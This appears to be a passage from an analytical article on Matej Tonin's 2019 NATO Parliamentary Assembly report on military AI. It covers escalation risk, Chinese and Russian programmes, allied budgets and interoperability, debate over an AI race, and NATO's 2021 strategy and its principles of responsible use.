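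### Speed and escalation

The summary of Tonin's report refers to "some potential strategic implications" but does not name them. His forecast about the military balance, which the NATO Parliamentary Assembly quoted, concerns who would win a war. He has no recorded remark on whether AI might start one by accident.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, was studying that danger at the time and produced three volumes on AI and nuclear risk. The first urged NATO members, Russia, China and India to discuss the subject with each other. A witness later told the UK Parliament that AI could give leaders faster analysis and a clearer picture of events, but might also shorten the time they had to decide, which would be especially dangerous between nuclear states. The speed that Tonin presented as a benefit could therefore be a risk if both sides had it, because each would know that the other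 could act within minutes and would feel pressure to act first.

The evidence for this is mostly reasoning and historical examples, since AI has not yet been decisive in any known crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. Faster software might have given him better evidence, or it might have sent the warning to his superiors before he had time to doubt it.

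## China, Russia and the allies: the comparison and the recommendations drawn from it

Tonin argued for spending more on military AI by comparing the allies with China. In London he called China's military AI efforts worrying and said the allies therefore had to invest more in research, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. He had told the committee earlier, in Bratislava, that China aimed to lead the world in AI and was developing a range of military systems that used it, the NATO Parliamentary Assembly reported, but neither account names any of the systems.

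Russia got much less space. The accounts of Tonin's two speeches mention no Russian AI programme. The fullest description of the written report is in the Swiss delegation's annual report on its work at the Assembly, *Rapport de la Délégation suisse auprès de l'Assemblée parlementaire de l'OTAN* (2019). It mentions Russia once, alongside China, as a country whose investment in military AI created a geopolitical challenge for the allies. According to the Swiss report, Tonin also wrote that some analysts ranked AI with nuclear weapons and aircraft as a technology that could transform national security, while others were more cautious. The other accounts don't mention this caution.

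Other speakers that year made similar comparisons. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, warned the Assembly that the West's technological lead was not guaranteed. Michael Clarke, a British defence analyst, expected the main breakthroughs to come from the United States, China and perhaps Russia, but not from Europe. If Clarke was right, the United States could keep pace with China while most other allies fell behind both.

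### What plans, speeches and budgets can show

In July 2017 China's government published a plan to match the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan is good evidence of what China's leaders want and where they will direct money, but not of military strength, because it covers the whole economy and gives local officials a reason to relabel old projects as AI. China's defence white paper of July 2019 described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, which suggests that the government did not think it had arrived.

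Purchasing records are better evidence, because an army has to decide what is worth paying for. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020. They estimated that China's armed forces spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the US military. The estimate depends on how much Chinese buying is secret, and the contracts don't show whether the systems work.

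Russia's AI capability fell well short of its rhetoric. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but an American estimate a few months later put Russia's annual domestic investment in AI at about $12.5 million. In 2018 Russia tested the Uran-9, an armed robotic vehicle, in Syria. A Russian military researcher later reported that its operators had lost contact with it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Putin signed a national AI strategy on 10 October 2019, three days before the committee adopted Tonin's report, but the strategy dealt mainly with the civilian economy. On the evidence of 2019, Tonin was right to give China more attention than Russia.

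Since then, Russia has gained years of experience using these systems in a major war, which China lacks. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described the V2U, a Russian attack drone with software that can search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian analysts found an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese-made computer board inside it. Recovered parts are stronger evidence than a speech, but they show little about how often a drone hits the right target. Russia also set up a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2025, as Ukraine had done.

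China has the stronger industry but less combat experience. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and large undersea drones. The next month, Reuters reported that the state arms company Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. The Georgetown researchers found 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. China's armed forces are clearly buying AI widely, but the country has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have little evidence of how well its systems would perform under jamming or in bad weather.

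### The allies in 2019 and 2021

The summary of Tonin's report does not list the countries covered by the "Euro-Atlantic snapshot". The accounts of his speeches include only one national example, the planned French ethics committee, but budgets and strategies from the time show how uneven the alliance was.

The United States was far ahead in funding. The Pentagon asked Congress for about $927 million for AI in the 2020 budget year, and had already published an AI strategy and set up a central AI office. In France, Florence Parly promised in April 2019 €100 million a year for AI until 2025 and a team of 200 specialists. Germany's national AI strategy of November 2018 said little about the armed forces.

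The American request was about eight times the French commitment. It was also larger than the entire defence budget of Slovenia, Tonin's own country, which was under $600 million, so the rapporteur had good reason to worry about allies that could never match American spending. As a share of total defence spending, though, France promised about twice as much as the United States (0.28% against 0.13%). Governments count AI spending differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the gap between these two allies came mostly from the size of their budgets.

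Two years later, Gray and Ertan (2021) surveyed NATO members' military AI for the alliance's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. They looked at strategies and deployment separately, which is useful because a country can publish an ambitious strategy without fielding any AI, or use AI in its equipment without a strategy. Even then, few allies had a public AI strategy specifically for defence. Britain, one of Europe's largest military spenders, did not publish one until June 2022. Any such survey relies heavily on what governments choose to disclose, so a secretive ally may look less advanced than it is.

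### What Tonin recommended

The accounts of the report and of Tonin's speeches contain four recommendations on policy:

- The allies that lead in defence technology should invest in AI research and development for defence.
- The technology gap between allies should stay small enough for their forces to work together.
- National governments, NATO and the European Union should help solve the problems AI creates, because armed forces cannot do so alone.
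- Governments should explain to their citizens why AI matters.

The Assembly had heard similar advice to invest in October 2017, when the US member Thomas Marino presented a report warning that NATO could lose its technological edge without more research spending (Radio Romania International, *Bucharest hosts NATO Parliamentary Assembly*, 2017). In 2022 the British member Nusrat Ghani again called for more investment and closer cooperation, but also warned that China and Russia may steal the results through espionage, which spending alone cannot prevent (Ghani, 2022).

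Tonin's recommendations on investment and on the gap between allies are also in tension. If the leading allies spend more and the rest do not, the gap grows. The recommendations are compatible only if the leaders share what they develop or the others buy it, and US export controls and commercial secrecy can obstruct both. It is unclear from the accounts how Tonin proposed to resolve this.

The recommendation on the European Union faced a different problem. *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation*, a paper on NATO's experience, points out that the European Commission left military AI out of its February 2020 white paper on AI. The EU has since funded military AI research through the European Defence Fund, which started in 2021, but its AI Act of 2024 exempts systems used only for military purposes.

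### Money, slow adoption and scarce specialists

Slow innovation is the least clear of the three obstacles Tonin named in Bratislava. The German Bundestag records it as a need to apply AI faster "in the commercial sector". This is probably a garbled form of the common complaint that armed forces are slow to adopt what companies have already built.

Fourteen members of Tonin's sub-committee heard that complaint two weeks later, on a visit to London and the south of England. One speaker told them that, outside a few niches, "the days of transforming technology through defence are over". According to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *Defence Innovation and Experimentation Vital to Maintain NATO's S&T Edge*, the main message of the visit was that allies had to turn research into usable equipment faster. Armed forces traditionally write a detailed specification, hold a competition and take delivery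 years later. This process suits warships better than software, which may be out of date before the competition ends.

Specialists are scarce partly because technology companies pay more than armies do. Some also refuse military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against the company's part in Project Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. Helena Legarda, a specialist on China's armed forces who spoke in Bratislava on the same day as Tonin, said that objections from employees and the public would defeat any attempt to copy China's top-down approach in Europe or the United States. Her view lends some support to Tonin's request that governments explain AI to their citizens, although an explanation may not persuade people who object to the weapons themselves. Companies have since become more willing to do military work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge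 not to build AI for weapons.

### How a technology gap breaks a joint operation

The accounts differ on how Tonin related the gap to interoperability. In his summary, interoperability is the way to bridge the gap, whereas in the Swiss Federal Assembly's version, interoperability problems arise if the gap grows too wide. Both can be true, because common standards can connect unequal forces, but only up to a point.

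Suppose one ally's drone finds a target, a second ally's staff decides how to respond and a third ally's artillery fires. The drone's software has to send the location, time and type of object in a format the other two can read. If one system labels both tanks and armoured ambulances "armoured vehicle" and another distinguishes between them, a simple conversion from the second system to the first loses the most important distinction.

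Even when the formats match, the same confidence score may reflect different accuracy. Suppose two allies' detectors each send 100 alerts marked "90% confident", but the first detector is right 90 times and the second only 60. A commander who trusts the scores expects 20 mistakes among the 200 alerts and gets 50. To avoid this, the allies would need to test both systems on the same images and share the results, but they may be reluctant to share results that reveal a weakness.

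Differences in speed cause trouble too. If one headquarters takes two minutes to process an alert and its partner takes thirty, the faster force must wait or leave its partner out. Rules of use may also differ, with one government requiring an officer to examine every target and another letting an officer approve a group of targets at once. If the artillery belongs to the stricter country, that country may have to refuse a target that its ally's software has already passed.

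NATO faced a similar problem during the 1999 Kosovo air campaign. Some allied aircraft lacked secure radios compatible with American ones, so crews had to pass information over open channels that Serbian forces could hear. The allies completed the campaign, but the United States had to supply most of the advanced equipment.

Common data formats and joint testing can fix much of this, and shared software can fix more. NATO's purchase of a Maven system for its operational command lets staff from different countries work from the same picture, but it also makes NATO dependent on one American company. Kunertova (2026) argues in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* that the alliance's advantage will come from integrating AI across its shared digital systems. On that view, Tonin's recommendation about the gap matters more than his recommendation that the leaders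 invest. Only governments, however, can reconcile different national rules on the use of force.

### Does talk of a race encourage haste?

Critics say this kind of comparison can create the danger it describes. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that the language of an AI race could lead governments to cut corners on safety, even if no race was under way. If each side believes the other is about to field a weapon, each has a reason to shorten its own tests.

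The exaggeration has a precedent. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and some intelligence estimates predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that they had only a handful, but the United States had already begun a large build-up of its own.

The usual reply is that the allies would not stop China or Russia by holding back. China published its plan two years before Tonin presented his report, and Russia has put targeting software on drones during a war in which it has strong reasons to use whatever works. This is a strong argument for research but a weaker one for rushing a system into service, because an ally can study a rival's technology and build its own system without deploying it before it passes its tests.

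Official statements have nevertheless put more emphasis on speed. In its revised AI strategy of 2024, NATO called it vital to use generative AI and similar technologies, "where applicable, as soon as possible". In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went further in a memorandum to the Pentagon, in which he treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. These statements are the kind of pressure that the critics predicted, though they do not prove that anyone has skipped a test. Kunertova warns that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation, and haste would make both more likely.

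In his recorded remarks, Tonin did not call for weaker testing, and he insisted on human control. The objection applies more to how governments might use his comparison than to what he asked them to do.

### What NATO did next, and whether the report had any influence

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. Sharma, in *NATO's AI Push and Military Implications*, describes its aim as speeding up the military use of AI. The strategy also commits the allies to six principles of responsible use, five of which closely resemble principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020.

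| NATO principle, 2021 | What it requires | Pentagon principle, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Follow national and international law | No separate principle |
| Responsibility and accountability | A person must answer for how the system is used | Responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | People must be able to understand and review the system | Traceable |
| Reliability | Define the system's uses and test it for them throughout its life | Reliable |
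| Governability | People must be able to notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off | Governable |
| Bias mitigation | Reduce unintended bias in the software and its data | Equitable |

The Pentagon's list is therefore a much more likely model for the principles than Tonin's report. The principles leave a lot open, including how much understanding is enough and how long a test should last, and each ally applies them to its own forces. In 2022 NATO created a review board to turn them into practical standards.

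Tonin was Slovenia's defence minister when allied defence ministers adopted the strategy. NATO decides by consensus, so the strategy needed Slovenia's agreement, which made him formally part of the decision. This does not show that he shaped the text, which allied officials had negotiated beforehand, or that anyone consulted his report of two years earlier.

The allies also agreed in 2021 to set up two bodies that address the obstacles he had named. An accelerator called DIANA gives start-ups grants and access to test sites, and the NATO Innovation Fund invests in young technology companies. The fund has €1 billion to spend over 15 years, or about €67 million a year, which is less than France alone had promised for military AI. Around two dozen allies paid into it at the start, but the United States, France and Slovenia did not. The accelerator is easier to trace to a group of experts appointed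 by Stoltenberg, which proposed in November 2020 that NATO consider its own version of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

The report is unlikely to have caused the 2024 revision of the strategy, which was mainly a response to the spread of generative AI. In June 2025 allied leaders returned to the problem of slow adoption and agreed to bring new technology into service, generally within two years.

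A NATO document that cited the report, or an official who remembered using it, would be stronger evidence of influence. The Assembly does sometimes influence NATO. According to the Deutscher Bundestag, NATO's chief scientist, Bryan Wells, told the committee shortly before the AI debate in London that NATO was carrying out the Assembly's recommendations for a bigger research budget and a wider range of research. Wells may have been polite because he was a guest, but he was referring to specific requests. There is no similar statement about Tonin's report. Its ideas were common in defence circles in 2019, so NATO could easily have reached the same policies without it.

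The Assembly took longer to make formal requests. In November 2024 it adopted Resolution 495, on the responsible use of military AI, which the Science and Technology Committee had presented in Montréal, according to the Assembly's *NATO Parliamentarians Highlight Need to Speed Up Defence Innovation*. The committee's new report on NATO and AI, produced that year, is a more obvious basis for the resolution than Tonin's. The Assembly reported that in 2025 Sven Clement urged allies to develop uncrewed systems while preserving interoperability and civilian oversight. Resolution 503, from the same year, appears to be the formal version of that request. Tonin had also been concerned with interoperability, and Clement had been his deputy on the sub-committee, so any influence the report had most plausibly came through Clement. But interoperability has been one of NATO's main concerns for decades,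 and Clement could have raised it without Tonin's report.
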